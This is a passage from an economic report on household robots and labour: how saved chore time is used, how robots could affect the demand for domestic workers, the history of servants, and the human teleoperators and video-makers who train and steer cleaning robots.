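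Dinkelman estimates that electricity raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points, or about 15,000 women. Households switched from wood to electric cooking, which would have saved a lot of time, since South Africans who gathered firewood, mainly women, spent an average of two working days a week on it. Wages for women seem to have fallen as more women looked for work, though this estimate is imprecise. She thinks some women also used electricity to earn money at home, for example by charging phones or making things to sell, in which case freed time explains only part of the rise in employment.

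Bensch, Gotz and Ankel-Peters (2020), in *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, repeated her analysis and doubted the result. They found that slope was related to employment even in areas that didn't get electricity, and that it also affected roads, which can bring jobs on their own. They add that slope predicts electrification too weakly for the size of the estimate to mean much. Electricity may well have helped women in KwaZulu-Natal into work, but the 9.5-point figure is not reliable evidence of how much.

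Other studies disagree about whether women benefit at all. According to *Access to Electricity and Gendered Labor Allocation*, van de Walle and colleagues found that electricity in India led men to do more paid work but had no significant effect on women's paid work. *Income Growth and Women's Work*, also about India, compares villages that received canal water with villages that didn't. In the villages with canals, both sexes moved out of farm work. Men mainly took other jobs, while women mainly did more unpaid work at home, probably because there were few jobs nearby that they could take. Women can only replace chores with paid work if suitable jobs exist and their families let them take those jobs.

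### Piped water in Tangiers

The clearest experiment on saved household time found that people used it for leisure. In *Happiness on Tap*, Devoto, Duflo and colleagues studied homeowners in Tangiers, Morocco, who had no water at home and fetched it from free public taps. They offered a randomly chosen group help with the paperwork and an interest-free loan to pay for a connection, and 69 percent accepted. Because the group was chosen at random, the difference between the groups could not have arisen because richer or busier families were more likely to get the offer.

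The home water connection meant that families no longer had to carry water from public taps. The water was no cleaner, since the taps were on the same network. Devoto and colleagues found that people spent the time they gained on leisure and social activities, not on productive work. Within six months, families reported substantially greater well-being, even though they now had a loan to repay. The published version of the study describes the improvement as lasting.

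This is encouraging evidence for robots, because almost anyone would call fetching water drudgery, and people paid to be rid of it. But free time may not have been the only reason people felt better. Families had quarrelled over water at home and with neighbours, and Devoto and colleagues found that the connections reduced these conflicts. A robot that washed up might also prevent some arguments, but it could cause others over who has to clear the floor for it.

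It isn't obvious why women in Tangiers rested while women in KwaZulu-Natal apparently went out to work. In Tangiers, few paid jobs may have been open to the people who used to fetch the water, or the free time may have come in pieces too short for a shift. Electricity also lets people earn money at home in ways that a tap usually doesn't.

Americans have also taken much of their saved time as leisure. Aguiar and Hurst estimate that women gained four to eight hours of leisure a week from 1965 to 2003, depending on what counts as leisure, mainly because they did less housework. Women's employment grew greatly over the same period, so the average woman seems to have used the saved time for both paid work and leisure.

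### Hired help as a precedent for robots

A hired cleaner does a whole chore, so what households do when human help becomes cheaper may be a better guide to the effects of household robots than the history of the washing machine.

In *Low-Skilled Immigration and the Labor Supply of Highly Skilled Women* (2011), Patricia Cortés and José Tessada studied whether women's working hours change when household services become cheaper. Immigrants with little schooling do much of the paid cleaning, gardening and laundry in American cities, and prices for these services fall when there are more such immigrants. Because immigrants tend to move where jobs are plentiful, Cortés and Tessada predicted each city's inflow from where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled. They then checked whether women's hours changed more in cities with larger predicted inflows.

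Immigration between 1980 and 2000 led women in the top quarter of the wage distribution to do about 20 minutes more paid work a week, do less housework and spend more on housekeeping. The increase in paid work was larger in professions that reward very long hours, such as law and medicine. Women with lower wages showed no comparable increase, presumably because a cleaner costs too much relative to what they could earn in the same time.

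Twenty minutes of extra working time is very little. According to Stancanelli and Stratton, American couples in 2003 spent 28 hours a week on housework, about 44 percent as much time as they spent in paid jobs. But immigration only made cleaners somewhat cheaper, and most households still didn't hire one. A robot that did most of the chores for a few dollars a day would be a much bigger change. The more useful finding may be that the women who gained working time were those who could already earn the most.

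Food delivery seems to have helped a wider group. *Online Food Delivery Platforms and Female Labor Force Participation* reports that women's employment in South Korea rose significantly in the three years after a delivery platform entered an area, even excluding jobs in food and drink. Dinner has to be made at a fixed time every evening, so having it delivered may do more than hiring a cleaner to help a woman keep a job with late shifts.

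Hong Kong offers a closer comparison to a robot that is always in the home, because families there can hire live-in domestic workers from abroad. Most come from the Philippines and Indonesia, and their wages are far below those of local workers. Cortés and Jessica Pan estimated in 2013 that this had raised employment among mothers of young children by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points relative to mothers of older children. That is a much larger effect than in the American study.

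Childcare probably explains the difference. A live-in worker can collect a child from nursery and stay with him until his mother comes home, but no robot on sale can safely do this. Robots that only clean and fold may therefore save time without enabling the mothers who have the least free time to take a job. Hertog and colleagues' projection of how many women automation could free for paid work depends on time savings that include some from care.

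### Whether buying time makes people happier

For *Buying time promotes happiness* (2017), Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. About 28 percent paid for help with tasks they disliked, such as cleaning or shopping, in a typical month. These people were more satisfied with their lives than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for income. Being short of time also seemed to harm their satisfaction less.

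People who hire cleaners may differ in other ways, though. They may be healthier, have calmer homes or be better at noticing what makes them miserable. The researchers therefore ran a small experiment, giving 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 on each of two weekends. Participants had to spend the money on something that saved time one weekend and on an object the other. When they bought time, they ended the day in a somewhat better mood and felt less short of time.

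Everyone in the experiment made both kinds of purchase, so differences between people who hire cleaners and people who don't can't explain the result. But the experiment measured mood on only two evenings, and the difference was modest. The participants knew what they had bought, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. A cleaner's first visit may also be more of a treat than the fiftieth. If people get used to a clean house, a robot would raise their happiness by less than the experiment suggests.

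In a later trial in Kenya, Whillans and Colin West (2022) gave working mothers in a poor urban settlement either vouchers for services such as laundry and prepared meals or the same value in cash, over several weeks. The vouchers did not improve the women's well-being more than the cash did. This is consistent with the Canadian result, because a woman who is short of money for food has good reasons to want cash. The Kenyan result suggests that buying time is especially valuable only to people whose more urgent needs are already met, who are also the people most able to buy a robot.

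Few people seem to think of buying time. When researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2 percent mentioned anything that would save time. Some of the Dutch millionaires they surveyed paid for no help at all, which the researchers suspect was a mistake. The millionaires may also have felt guilty about paying someone else to clean up after them, in which case a robot might suit them better than a cleaner, or they may have liked doing their own chores.

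### Whether a job counts as freedom

People tend to feel worse at their jobs than while doing chores, so moving from housework to paid work would often make those hours less enjoyable. But hourly ratings of enjoyment leave out what the pay lets people do afterwards, which is the main reason they go to work.

Women who took paid jobs still had housework to do. Scott and Pavlisa cite Joann Vanek's finding that American wives with jobs did 26 hours of housework a week, compared with 55 for other wives. A woman with a 40-hour job therefore worked 66 hours a week, 11 more than a full-time housewife. Husbands of employed wives gave little extra help, mostly with tasks such as shopping. By reducing those 26 hours, a robot could help a woman who already has a job more clearly than a washing machine that helped her get one.

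A wife's wage can give her freedom that more leisure can't. A husband and wife may want different things, although Becker's model treats a family as having a single set of wishes. The higher earner often has more say. Scott and Pavlisa note that households generally bought entertainment goods such as televisions sooner than labour-saving machines. They suggest this may be partly because husbands put their own entertainment ahead of their wives' housework. A wife with her own income can buy a washing machine herself, and can more easily leave a bad marriage.

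Governments and employers have their own reasons to count the move into paid work as progress. Hertog and colleagues mention labour shortages in Japan and the UK as a reason to study what automation could do for employment. In Greenwood and colleagues' model, GDP rises by 30 percent between 1900 and 1980 because more women take jobs. Time spent with friends, as in Tangiers, would have added nothing to GDP. Whether employment rises is therefore poor evidence of whether a robot has freed anyone.

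People seem to be the best judges of how to use their own time, but their choices are good evidence of what they want only if they had a real alternative. A woman who takes a job because her husband insists on it, or stays at home because he forbids it, hasn't shown which she prefers. Competition can also limit choice. If most lawyers at a firm have robots at home and use the saved time to work late, a colleague who would rather go home may lose a promotion. She could end up with fewer chores but longer office hours, and no more control over her evenings.

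Working to pay for a robot can use up the time it saves. A woman who earns $20 an hour has to work about 25 hours a month, before tax, to pay for a NEO subscription. If she works those hours as extra shifts and the robot saves her 25 hours of chores, her free time doesn't change. She may still want the robot if she prefers her job to mopping. A cleaner who took on extra shifts to pay for the robot would spend those hours doing similar work for other people.

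## What robots could do to paid domestic workers

A cleaner can take on extra shifts only if other households still want a person to clean for them. Robots could reduce that demand, or they could mostly do chores in homes that never hired anyone. The outcome also matters to other domestic workers, meaning people paid to work in or for private households, such as cooks, nannies, carers, gardeners and drivers.

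### Who domestic workers are

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for employment, estimates that there were 80 million domestic workers in 2025, up from 75.6 million in 2019. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026) reports that their share of total employment stayed at around 2.2 percent, so their number grew mainly because total employment grew. About half live in Asia and the Pacific. The true total is probably higher, because the ILO's earlier count covered only people whose main job was domestic work.

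The table gives the ILO's figures for 2025, several of them from Boada Mola (2026), in *Informalidad sigue muy extendida entre los trabajadores domésticos*.

| Domestic workers worldwide, 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Women | 77.2% |
| Informally employed | 83.1% (66.5 million people) |
| Average monthly pay, relative to other employees | 53.3% |
| The same for women | 48% |
| The same for men | 65.8% |
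| The same for informal workers | 48.7% |
| Working at least 49 hours a week | 35.2% |
| Working at least 60 hours a week | 14.6% |

Informal workers lack effective labour and social protection, either because the law excludes them or because their employers ignore it. Many domestic workers are also migrants. The International Domestic Workers Federation, which represents domestic workers' unions and associations, estimates that 12 million are migrants, or about 16 percent of all domestic workers by the older 2019 count (IDWF, 2025).

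Domestic workers' pay has fallen further behind since 2019, when they earned 56.4 percent as much as other employees. General-purpose robots can't be the reason, since hardly any were in use in homes. The 2025 figures also don't show a fall in the number of domestic workers. They are a useful baseline for measuring any later effect of robots, but they don't show how large that effect will be.

### Cleaning and care

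The ILO's *Making decent work a reality for domestic workers* (2021) divides household care into direct and indirect care. Direct care is face-to-face, such as feeding a baby or helping an older man bathe. Indirect care keeps the home fit to live in and includes cleaning, cooking and laundry. In most countries with data, women in domestic work are mainly cleaners, general helpers and direct carers, while men are more often drivers, cooks, gardeners or security guards.

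Cleaners are much more exposed to robots than carers are. The experts surveyed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues expected machines to save a much larger share of the time spent on housework than of the time spent on care. The British Academy's *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?* suggests that cleaners' paid work could disappear. No robot now comes close to doing all of that work, and one that vacuums but doesn't clean the bathroom would replace only some of a cleaner's hours.

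The figure of 80 million therefore greatly overstates how many people are likely to lose work to robots soon. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Domestic Workers Chartbook* (2020) counted about 2.2 million domestic workers. Only about one in six were house cleaners, and most of the others looked after older people, disabled people or children.

Many domestic workers do both housework and care work, however. A nanny may do the family's laundry while the baby sleeps, and a live-in worker may cook, clean and care for a grandmother. If a robot took over the laundry, the family would still need someone to look after the baby, so the nanny would probably keep her job. A robot could also make life easier for the third of domestic workers who work at least 49 hours a week. A live-in worker on a monthly wage might finish at seven instead of nine and earn the same.

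She would benefit only if her employer let her stop at seven. An employer who had already paid for her whole day might ask her to clean the windows instead. Employers might also watch workers more closely. The British Academy article warns that software for managing cleaners will collect data on how fast they work, which could make the job worse even for those who keep it.

### How automation changes the demand for workers

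The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the best-known framework for such questions in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Cleaning a flat, for example, includes picking up clothes, vacuuming, scrubbing the bath and noticing problems such as a leaking ceiling. A new machine changes the demand for workers in three main ways.

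1. It displaces people from the tasks it takes over.
2. It lowers costs, so customers buy more of the service and have more money to spend on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect.
3. It may create new tasks for people, such as supervising robots. They call this reinstatement.

The effects combine in a simple equation:

total pay = total spending on the service × share of that spending that goes to workers.

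When a household pays an independent cleaner, nearly all the money goes to a worker. A robot lowers workers' share of the spending because some of the money now pays for the machine. Workers as a group can still earn more if total spending grows enough, or if new tasks raise their share again.

A mediocre robot can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Suppose a cleaner charges $40 an hour and a robot does the same work for $38. Many customers might switch, but a saving of $2 would attract few new ones, so cleaners would lose work and almost nobody would gain much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like this "so-so" technologies. A robot that charged $10 an hour would displace more cleaners, but many more homes could afford it, and customers would have a lot of money left to spend on other things.

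The money households save by using robots can create jobs for people elsewhere. Arduengo and Sentis (2018), in *The Robot Economy*, describe an unsettled debate in which optimists expect rising incomes to increase demand for work that robots can't do. A family that spends less on cleaning might hire a carer for more hours. The cleaner gains only if she can do that job and wants it.

In factories, displacement seems to have outweighed the other effects, at least locally. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared American areas by how many robots their industries adopted between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. The effect may be different in homes, because most households have no paid domestic worker to displace.

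### Why servants disappeared

Domestic service was the most common job for women in Britain and the United States in the late nineteenth century, but it shrank sharply during the twentieth. George Stigler's *Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900–1940* (1946) reports that the number of servants fell relative to the number of families, even though families were getting richer and rich families hired the most servants.

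Household appliances spread over the same decades, so they may have pushed servants out. Or servants may have left for better jobs, and households bought machines because they could no longer find help. Wages should help to separate these explanations, since servants' pay should have fallen if machines reduced demand for them and risen if servants left by choice.

During the Second World War, the share of employed Black women in the United States who worked in domestic service fell from about 60 percent in 1940 to 45 percent in 1944, according to wartime government figures. New appliances can't explain much of that fall, because the government stopped most production of washing machines and refrigerators for homes in 1942. War industries needed workers and paid better, and households complained that maids were scarce and expensive.

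Most of the women who left domestic service did not return permanently. In *Black Progress* (1998), Abigail and Stephan Thernstrom report that by the late 1990s only 2.2 percent of employed Black women were domestic servants, while 60 percent had white-collar jobs. Discrimination had kept Black women out of white-collar work for decades. Their exit from service was mostly an escape, and few people would want to reverse it.

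British servants also left when they had alternatives. Hundreds of thousands of women gave up domestic service for other work during the First World War. In the 1920s, when jobs were scarce, the number of servants rose again, partly because officials could refuse unemployment benefit to a woman who turned down a servant's job. Live-in servants became rare after the Second World War. Yet few households in the 1953 survey that Scott and Pavlisa analysed had a washing machine or refrigerator, so these machines came too late to have replaced most British servants. Smaller houses, gas cookers and vacuum cleaners, however, had already made it easier to manage without a servant.

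Immigration and inequality mattered too. American laws of 1921 and 1924 sharply reduced immigration from Europe, which had supplied many maids. Cortés and Tessada found that in a later period, more immigration led highly paid women to spend more on housekeeping. People hire help most readily when they earn far more than the helper does. In *The Macrosociology of Paid Domestic Labor* (1998), Ruth Milkman, Ellen Reese and Benita Roth compared large American cities and found that domestic work was more common where incomes were more unequal.

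New technology can increase the number of domestic workers. Hertog and colleagues cite the economists Krenz and Strulik, who argue that digital technology has brought back a servant economy by raising the pay of skilled professionals relative to everyone else, which let them hire people to do their chores. If AI widened that pay gap further, demand for cleaners could grow even as robots took over some of their tasks.

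Machines displaced some domestic workers, probably most clearly laundresses. But the evidence suggests that servants mostly left for better jobs and that appliances helped households cope without them.

This history is only partly reassuring for today's cleaners. Leaving service was good for women because factories and offices were hiring. During the Depression, women in New York who had lost other jobs waited on street corners for a few hours of cleaning at very low pay. Losing hours to a robot would not in itself get a cleaner a better job. If she is 55, speaks little of the local language and has no work permit, she may have fewer options than a maid had in 1943.

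### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Some of the best evidence on how robots affect care jobs comes from nursing homes in Japan, which Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Each robot did only part of a carer's job. They included sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed and machines that help to lift people.

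Comparing care homes with and without robots could mislead, because a growing home may both hire staff and buy robots. The researchers instead compared regions of Japan whose governments subsidised robots more or less generously. If a subsidy affects staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, any extra difference in staffing between regions with large and small subsidies should come from the robots.

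A study of nursing homes found that robots increased employment. The extra staff were care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff. But the monthly pay of regular nurses fell. The researchers think this may be because they worked fewer burdensome night shifts. If so, these nurses may or may not be better off, since they earn less but get more sleep.

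The same researchers followed up with *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), which tracked individual homes over time and asked which tasks the robots did. Homes that adopted robots again tended to have more staff and keep them longer, especially when the robots monitored residents. Carers shifted towards tasks that need a human touch. The homes also used physical restraints less often, and fewer residents had pressure sores. This looks like the optimistic version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, in which a machine takes some tasks and makes people more useful at the rest.

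More jobs could also mean that the robots made extra work. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he reports that staff had to move the machines, clean them and watch residents who were using them, and that staff gradually stopped using some of the robots. An increase in staff is good for people who want jobs, but it doesn't prove that the robots saved any labour.

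The same outcome is less likely for private cleaners. Japanese nursing homes were short of staff, and regulations set a minimum number of carers for each resident, so managers had little reason or freedom to cut jobs. A household faces no such rule and can tell the cleaner to stop coming. The nursing home results are more relevant to people who care for older people at home, because their clients still need someone with them even if a machine helps with lifting.

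### Whether robots would find new customers

The founder of Tau Robotics, whose remotely operated humanoids clean homes in San Francisco, says the service "mainly just makes the market bigger". Many of his first customers had no cleaner or hired one infrequently, he said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). If he is right, the robots displace few cleaners, and the operators' jobs are additional.

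The claim is plausible. Tau charges $30 an hour, less than the $40 that one newsletter estimates for household help, and some people may feel more comfortable with a robot than with a stranger in the room. People who already have a good cleaner have little reason to switch to a robot that does less. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told ABC News he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. If he is right, they can't take much work from cleaners.

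That last reason would no longer apply if the robots improved. The people who hire a clumsy robot in its first month are probably curious about robots, and their habits are a poor guide to who would hire a good one. In GFU and Oliver Wyman's German survey, people who already paid for help were more open to robots, which suggests that later customers could include many who now employ cleaners.

The founder also gave no figures, so "many" could mean a third of the customers. He has an interest in saying that his company isn't taking anyone's job. Some customers who used to hire a cleaner now and then may now hire one less often. Customers join by invitation, so they may not resemble the people who would sign up if anyone could.

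Tau's price may not last either. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make and that the pilot is open to 1,000 households. If a robot did six hours of paid cleaning a day, 250 days a year, for three years, the machine alone would cost about $11 an hour. That leaves about $19 an hour for the operator, the van and everything else, and San Francisco's minimum wage was already $19.18 in 2025. Tau is probably losing money on each visit. To make a profit, it would have to charge more, which would put off new customers, or use less of an operator's time, leaving fewer jobs per robot.

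Gatsby, a rival start-up also based in San Francisco, charges a flat $150 a visit, which it says roughly matches the price of human cleaning services in the city, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. At that price, the service would mainly appeal to households that could already afford a cleaner. The company also says its robots work without a live operator, which would mean less work for operators.

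A much better test of the founder's claim would be to ask new customers how many hours of cleaning they paid for before and after they started using the robot. At present, any effect on the city's cleaners must be tiny. KTVU reported that Tau had eight robots. Even if all eight worked 40 hours a week, they would do 320 hours of cleaning, about as much as 11 people working 30 hours each. An effect that small would not show up in city wage statistics.

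### Counting the hours lost and gained

The effect on cleaners depends heavily on new customers and on how much human help the robots need. Suppose 100 homes each pay for three hours of cleaning a week, 300 hours in all, which employs ten cleaners for 30 hours each. If robots take over 60 percent of this work, cleaners lose 180 hours a week, as much as six of them worked.

Robots now do those 180 hours, plus three hours a week for each new customer. With 400 new customers, they work 180 + 1,200 = 1,380 hours a week. If each robot hour needs m minutes of human labour, the change in total human work is

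change in human hours = robot hours × m/60 − hours cleaners lose.

The table shows the result for three different numbers of new customers, assuming that a robot takes as long as a person to do the same cleaning.

| Human minutes per robot hour | No new customers | 120 new customers | 400 new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | +360 | +1,200 |
| 30 | −90 | +90 | +510 |
| 15 | −135 | −45 | +165 |
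| 8 | −156 | −108 | +4 |
| 5 | −165 | −135 | −65 |
| 1 | −177 | −171 | −157 |

Tau is in the top row, because one operator controls each robot for the whole visit. With that much human help, even a modest number of new customers creates more human work than the cleaners lose. Weave's laundromat robot needed a little under five minutes of help an hour. Robots that needed so little help would reduce total human work even with 400 new customers, because the break-even point is then 60 × 180/1,380, or just under eight minutes of help an hour.

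Four hundred new customers is also a lot. If one home in ten has a cleaner, as in the example at the start of this subject, there are 900 homes without one for every 100 with one. Gaining 400 customers would mean signing up 44 percent of those 900 homes. Robot vacuums are much cheaper, yet only 13 percent of American homes have one. In the middle column, which uses a similar share (about 120 homes), human hours start to fall once a robot needs less than 20 minutes of help an hour.

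Total pay can fall even if total hours rise. Suppose there are 400 new customers and each robot hour needs ten minutes of an operator's time. Operators then work 230 hours a week, more than the 180 hours cleaners lose. But if cleaners earned $40 an hour and operators earn $25, cleaners lose $7,200 a week while operators gain $5,750.

The same case illustrates Acemoglu and Restrepo's equation. Before the robots, households spent $12,000 a week on cleaning, all of which went to cleaners. At $30 per robot hour, they now spend $46,200, of which about 23 percent goes to cleaners and operators. Spending has almost quadrupled, but cleaners and operators together earn about 12 percent less than cleaners did before. These figures leave out the people who build and repair the robots, whose pay could make up the difference.

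A cleaner would also find it hard to cope if all her clients cut their hours equally. If each visit shrank from three hours to 72 minutes, she would still have to travel to every home. She might drop the more distant clients or charge more per visit, which would make the robot look even cheaper by comparison. If she instead lost six of her ten clients and kept three-hour visits with the other four, she would earn the same from cleaning but spend much less time travelling.

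Cleaners bear these losses whatever the outcomes in the table. A suburban household that gets its first weekly clean benefits, as does an operator who wanted an indoor job, but these gains don't help a cleaner pay her rent unless she becomes an operator.

### Poorer countries, hotels and laundries

Most domestic workers live in countries where a robot would cost far more than hiring a worker. According to WIEGO's *Domestic workers worldwide*, 82 percent of them are in developing and emerging countries. If a family pays a full-time helper $200 a month, a NEO subscription at $499 a month would cost about two and a half times as much, and the robot would do much less. Robots would have to become very cheap, or wages rise a lot, before such a family had a financial reason to switch.

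Rich households in rich countries are more likely to switch to robots first. That could still affect poorer countries, because many of the cleaners in those households are migrants who send money home. The richer countries of the Middle East depend especially heavily on domestic workers. According to WIEGO, 47 percent of employed women there do this work. Many live with their employers and also look after children, which gives them some protection from robots for now.

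Hotels and commercial laundries may have more reason than households to buy the same machines. Hotel rooms are alike, the sheets come in a few sizes, and one employee can help several robots at once. A business can also use a robot for more hours a week. A $50,000 robot that lasts three years costs a little over $5 an hour if it works 60 hours a week, but about $46 an hour in a home where it works one hour a day.

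Robots trained in homes could therefore displace hotel housekeepers and laundry workers, whom the ILO doesn't count as domestic workers, before they displace many private cleaners. Laundromats already use folding robots. Private cleaners could then suffer even if their clients have no robots, because housekeepers who lose hotel jobs may offer to clean houses for less. Private cleaners who lose clients would also find fewer openings in hotels, where they would normally look for work.

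Hotel workers are often better placed than private cleaners to bargain over robots, because a hotel is a single employer with many staff. A union can negotiate over when the hotel brings in robots and what happens to the people whose tasks they take over. A cleaner with ten clients would have to negotiate with ten households, each of which can replace her without consulting anyone.

### What domestic workers' organisations want

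Domestic workers' organisations have mostly asked for basic labour rights, and want them in place before new technology arrives. In a statement on automation and digital technology, IDWF (2023) argued that technology can help domestic workers only if they already have standard protections, and that workers should have a central say in developing and owning it. The federation was partly concerned with online platforms that match cleaners with clients, and warned that workers who depend on one can lose their living if the company changes its rules or goes bankrupt.

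The argument applies equally to robots. A cleaner with a contract, a notice period and a pension has some time to adjust when a client buys a machine. The federation's point about ownership is harder to apply, since few cleaners could afford a $50,000 robot. A cooperative of 20 cleaners might be able to buy one at $2,500 each, and the members could then clean the bathrooms while the robot did the floors. Some domestic workers' groups already own the platforms through which they find clients, so the idea isn't far-fetched. However, a cooperative would also have to pay for repairs and insurance.

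The federation's more recent demands are broader. IDWF's *We Care for the World. Who Cares for Us?* (2026) calls for fair wages, social protection, safe conditions and equal rights for migrants. It also calls on more governments to ratify and apply ILO Convention 189, the 2011 treaty that gives domestic workers the same basic rights as other workers. Forty countries have ratified the convention.

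Progress has been slow. Governments, employers and domestic workers met in Montevideo in November 2026 to discuss the next steps but failed to agree on a roadmap, according to IDWF's *15 Years After C189* (2026). In June, the ILO had adopted its first convention on platform work, which IDWF welcomed in *114th International Labour Conference* (2026). Once countries ratify it, the convention could help cleaners who find clients through apps, but it would change little for those whose clients pay them directly in cash.

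### What protection a displaced cleaner would have

Most domestic workers who lost work to a robot would get no help. The ILO found that only 6 percent have the full range of social protection, including unemployment benefit, sick pay and a pension, according to Disability Insider's *Only six per cent of domestic workers have comprehensive social protection*. About half have no legal right to any of it. Many of the others have a legal right but no coverage, because their employers never registered them.

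An informal cleaner has no contract to enforce, so a client can dismiss her by message the day before she is due to work. Even if she cleaned that home for ten years, she usually gets no severance pay. If she later applies for benefits, she may also be unable to prove that she ever had the job.

Ordinary unemployment insurance would often fail to help a domestic worker even if she had it, because robots are likely to take only some of her hours. A woman who loses four of her ten clients is poorer but still employed. South African law addresses this problem by letting a domestic worker with several employers claim benefits when one of them ends her job, provided that her remaining income is low enough. Few other countries have such a rule, and it helps only workers whose employers have registered them.

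Migrant domestic workers can lose their right to stay in the country as well as their income. In Hong Kong, a live-in domestic worker whose contract ends early normally has to leave within two weeks. If her employer replaced her with a robot, she might have to go home still owing money to the agency that found her the job. Letting her stay long enough to look for another employer would cost the government little and make the loss much less damaging.

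Registering more domestic workers would help most of them. In France, households can pay cleaners through a scheme that registers the cleaners for social security, and get half the cost back through their taxes. With a subsidy like that, a cleaner who charged €24 an hour would cost the household €12, so a robot would have to be very cheap to compete with her. However, taxpayers cover the difference, and much of the benefit goes to households that could afford a cleaner without it.

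Registration would also help researchers measure how robots affect these workers. When a household stops employing a cleaner it paid in cash, no official record changes, so thousands of informal workers could lose hours before researchers or officials noticed. KQED reports that a county official in California has proposed permits for humanoid robots, partly to watch for job losses. Permits would show where the robots were, but the county would also need to know who had cleaned those homes before.

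## The human labour that household robots need

Permits would show how many robots are in a county's homes, but not how many people steer them, repair them and make the recordings they learn from. A robot removes labour when a household gets an equally clean floor for fewer hours of human work in total. If someone in an office spends the saved hours steering the robot, the labour has only moved to another person.

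### Steering robots for a living

Tau's operators are background-checked employees who work in the company's San Francisco building, according to PYMNTS. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the operator decides when the robot does a task alone and when to take over. Tau usually sends two robots, so a one-hour visit takes two hours of operators' time. If the $30 fee covers both robots, paying two operators the city's minimum wage would cost more than the customer pays.

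Other operators steer robots mainly to produce training data. In Shenzhen, Knight watched a worker in a headset mime taking a shirt off a hanger and folding it, while a small humanoid copied each movement in a mock apartment (*Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*). The work can be at least as repetitive as housework. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla wanted people who could walk for over seven hours a day and were between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 11 tall, a height range that would rule out most women.

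The best-documented remote operators work with shop robots rather than household robots. About 60 young people in a Manila office monitor robots that restock shelves in over 300 Tokyo convenience stores, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which retells an investigation by the news site Rest of World. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and helps it pick the can up. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that the operators earn about as much as call-centre agents and that the headsets can make them ill.

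### Folding towels for the camera

Many other people train robots without touching one. They strap a camera or phone to their heads and film their hands doing chores. Micro1, a Californian data company, has about 4,000 people doing this in 71 countries, according to Yang in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Yang reports that the company expects at least ten hours of video a week from each person. Together they send over 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours each, so for most it is a part-time job. The founder of Objectways, another data company, told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable.

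Some people film in studios. Business Report's *These workers are training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate who folds towels in a fake apartment in India, a job she called "tolerable". She makes around 90 videos a day, each about four minutes long, which comes to about six hours of filming.

Pay differs greatly between countries. Moneywise reports that New Yorkers can film their chores for a company called Shift. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) describes stallholders who wear cameras while they work.

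| Work | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Tesla's humanoids (Fortune) | United States, 2024 | $25.25–48 an hour |
| Supervising shop robots (Outsource Accelerator) | Manila | $250–315 a month, or about $1.45–1.80 an hour if full-time |
| Filming chores at home (Moneywise) | New York | $20 an hour plus bonuses |
| Filming chores at home (Business Report) | Chennai | 250 rupees an hour, just over $2 |
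| Filming market work (Newslaundry) | Bengaluru | 300 rupees an hour, about $3 |

The Indian rates for filming chores are good by local standards. Sharma and Pandya reported in April 2026 that Indian apps were offering customers house help for $1 an hour, less than half what a woman in Chennai gets for filming herself in her own kitchen. But monthly income depends as much on the number of paid hours as on the rate. Eastern Eye's *Tech startups reshape India's domestic work sector with app bookings* (2026) mentions a house helper who earns around 45,000 rupees a month through one of these apps. At 250 rupees an hour, someone filming chores would need 180 paid hours a month to match her.

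### Human minutes per robot hour

How much labour a robot removes depends heavily on how much human help it needs:

human minutes per robot hour = 60 × hours of human help ÷ hours the robot works.

| Robots | Human minutes per robot hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, cleaning homes | 60 | One operator per robot for the whole visit |
| X Square Robot, cleaning homes | At least 60 | An engineer in the home watches throughout |
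| Weave, folding in a laundromat | Just under 5 | Help given, without operators' waiting time |
| Telexistence, stocking shops | About 1 to 3 | One operator for up to 50 robots |

The estimate for Telexistence, which makes the Tokyo shop robots, depends on how operator time is counted. An operator steps in about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time. That is at most 250 minutes of help for 400 robot hours, or about 0.6 minutes per robot hour. Counting the whole shift, which her employer pays for, raises the figure to 1.2 minutes. An estimate based on total staff hours is higher. If the 60 operators each work 40 hours a week, and 300 robots run day and night, each robot hour takes nearly three minutes of an operator's time.

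Holistic News also reports that the robots run by themselves 96 percent of the time. If so, two robots out of 50 would need help at any moment, on average, and one operator could not help both at once. Either operators usually look after fewer than 50 robots, or the 96 percent figure measures something else.

Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* points out that press reports don't establish how often Tau's operators intervene. Outsiders therefore can't judge how close the company is to giving each operator several robots.

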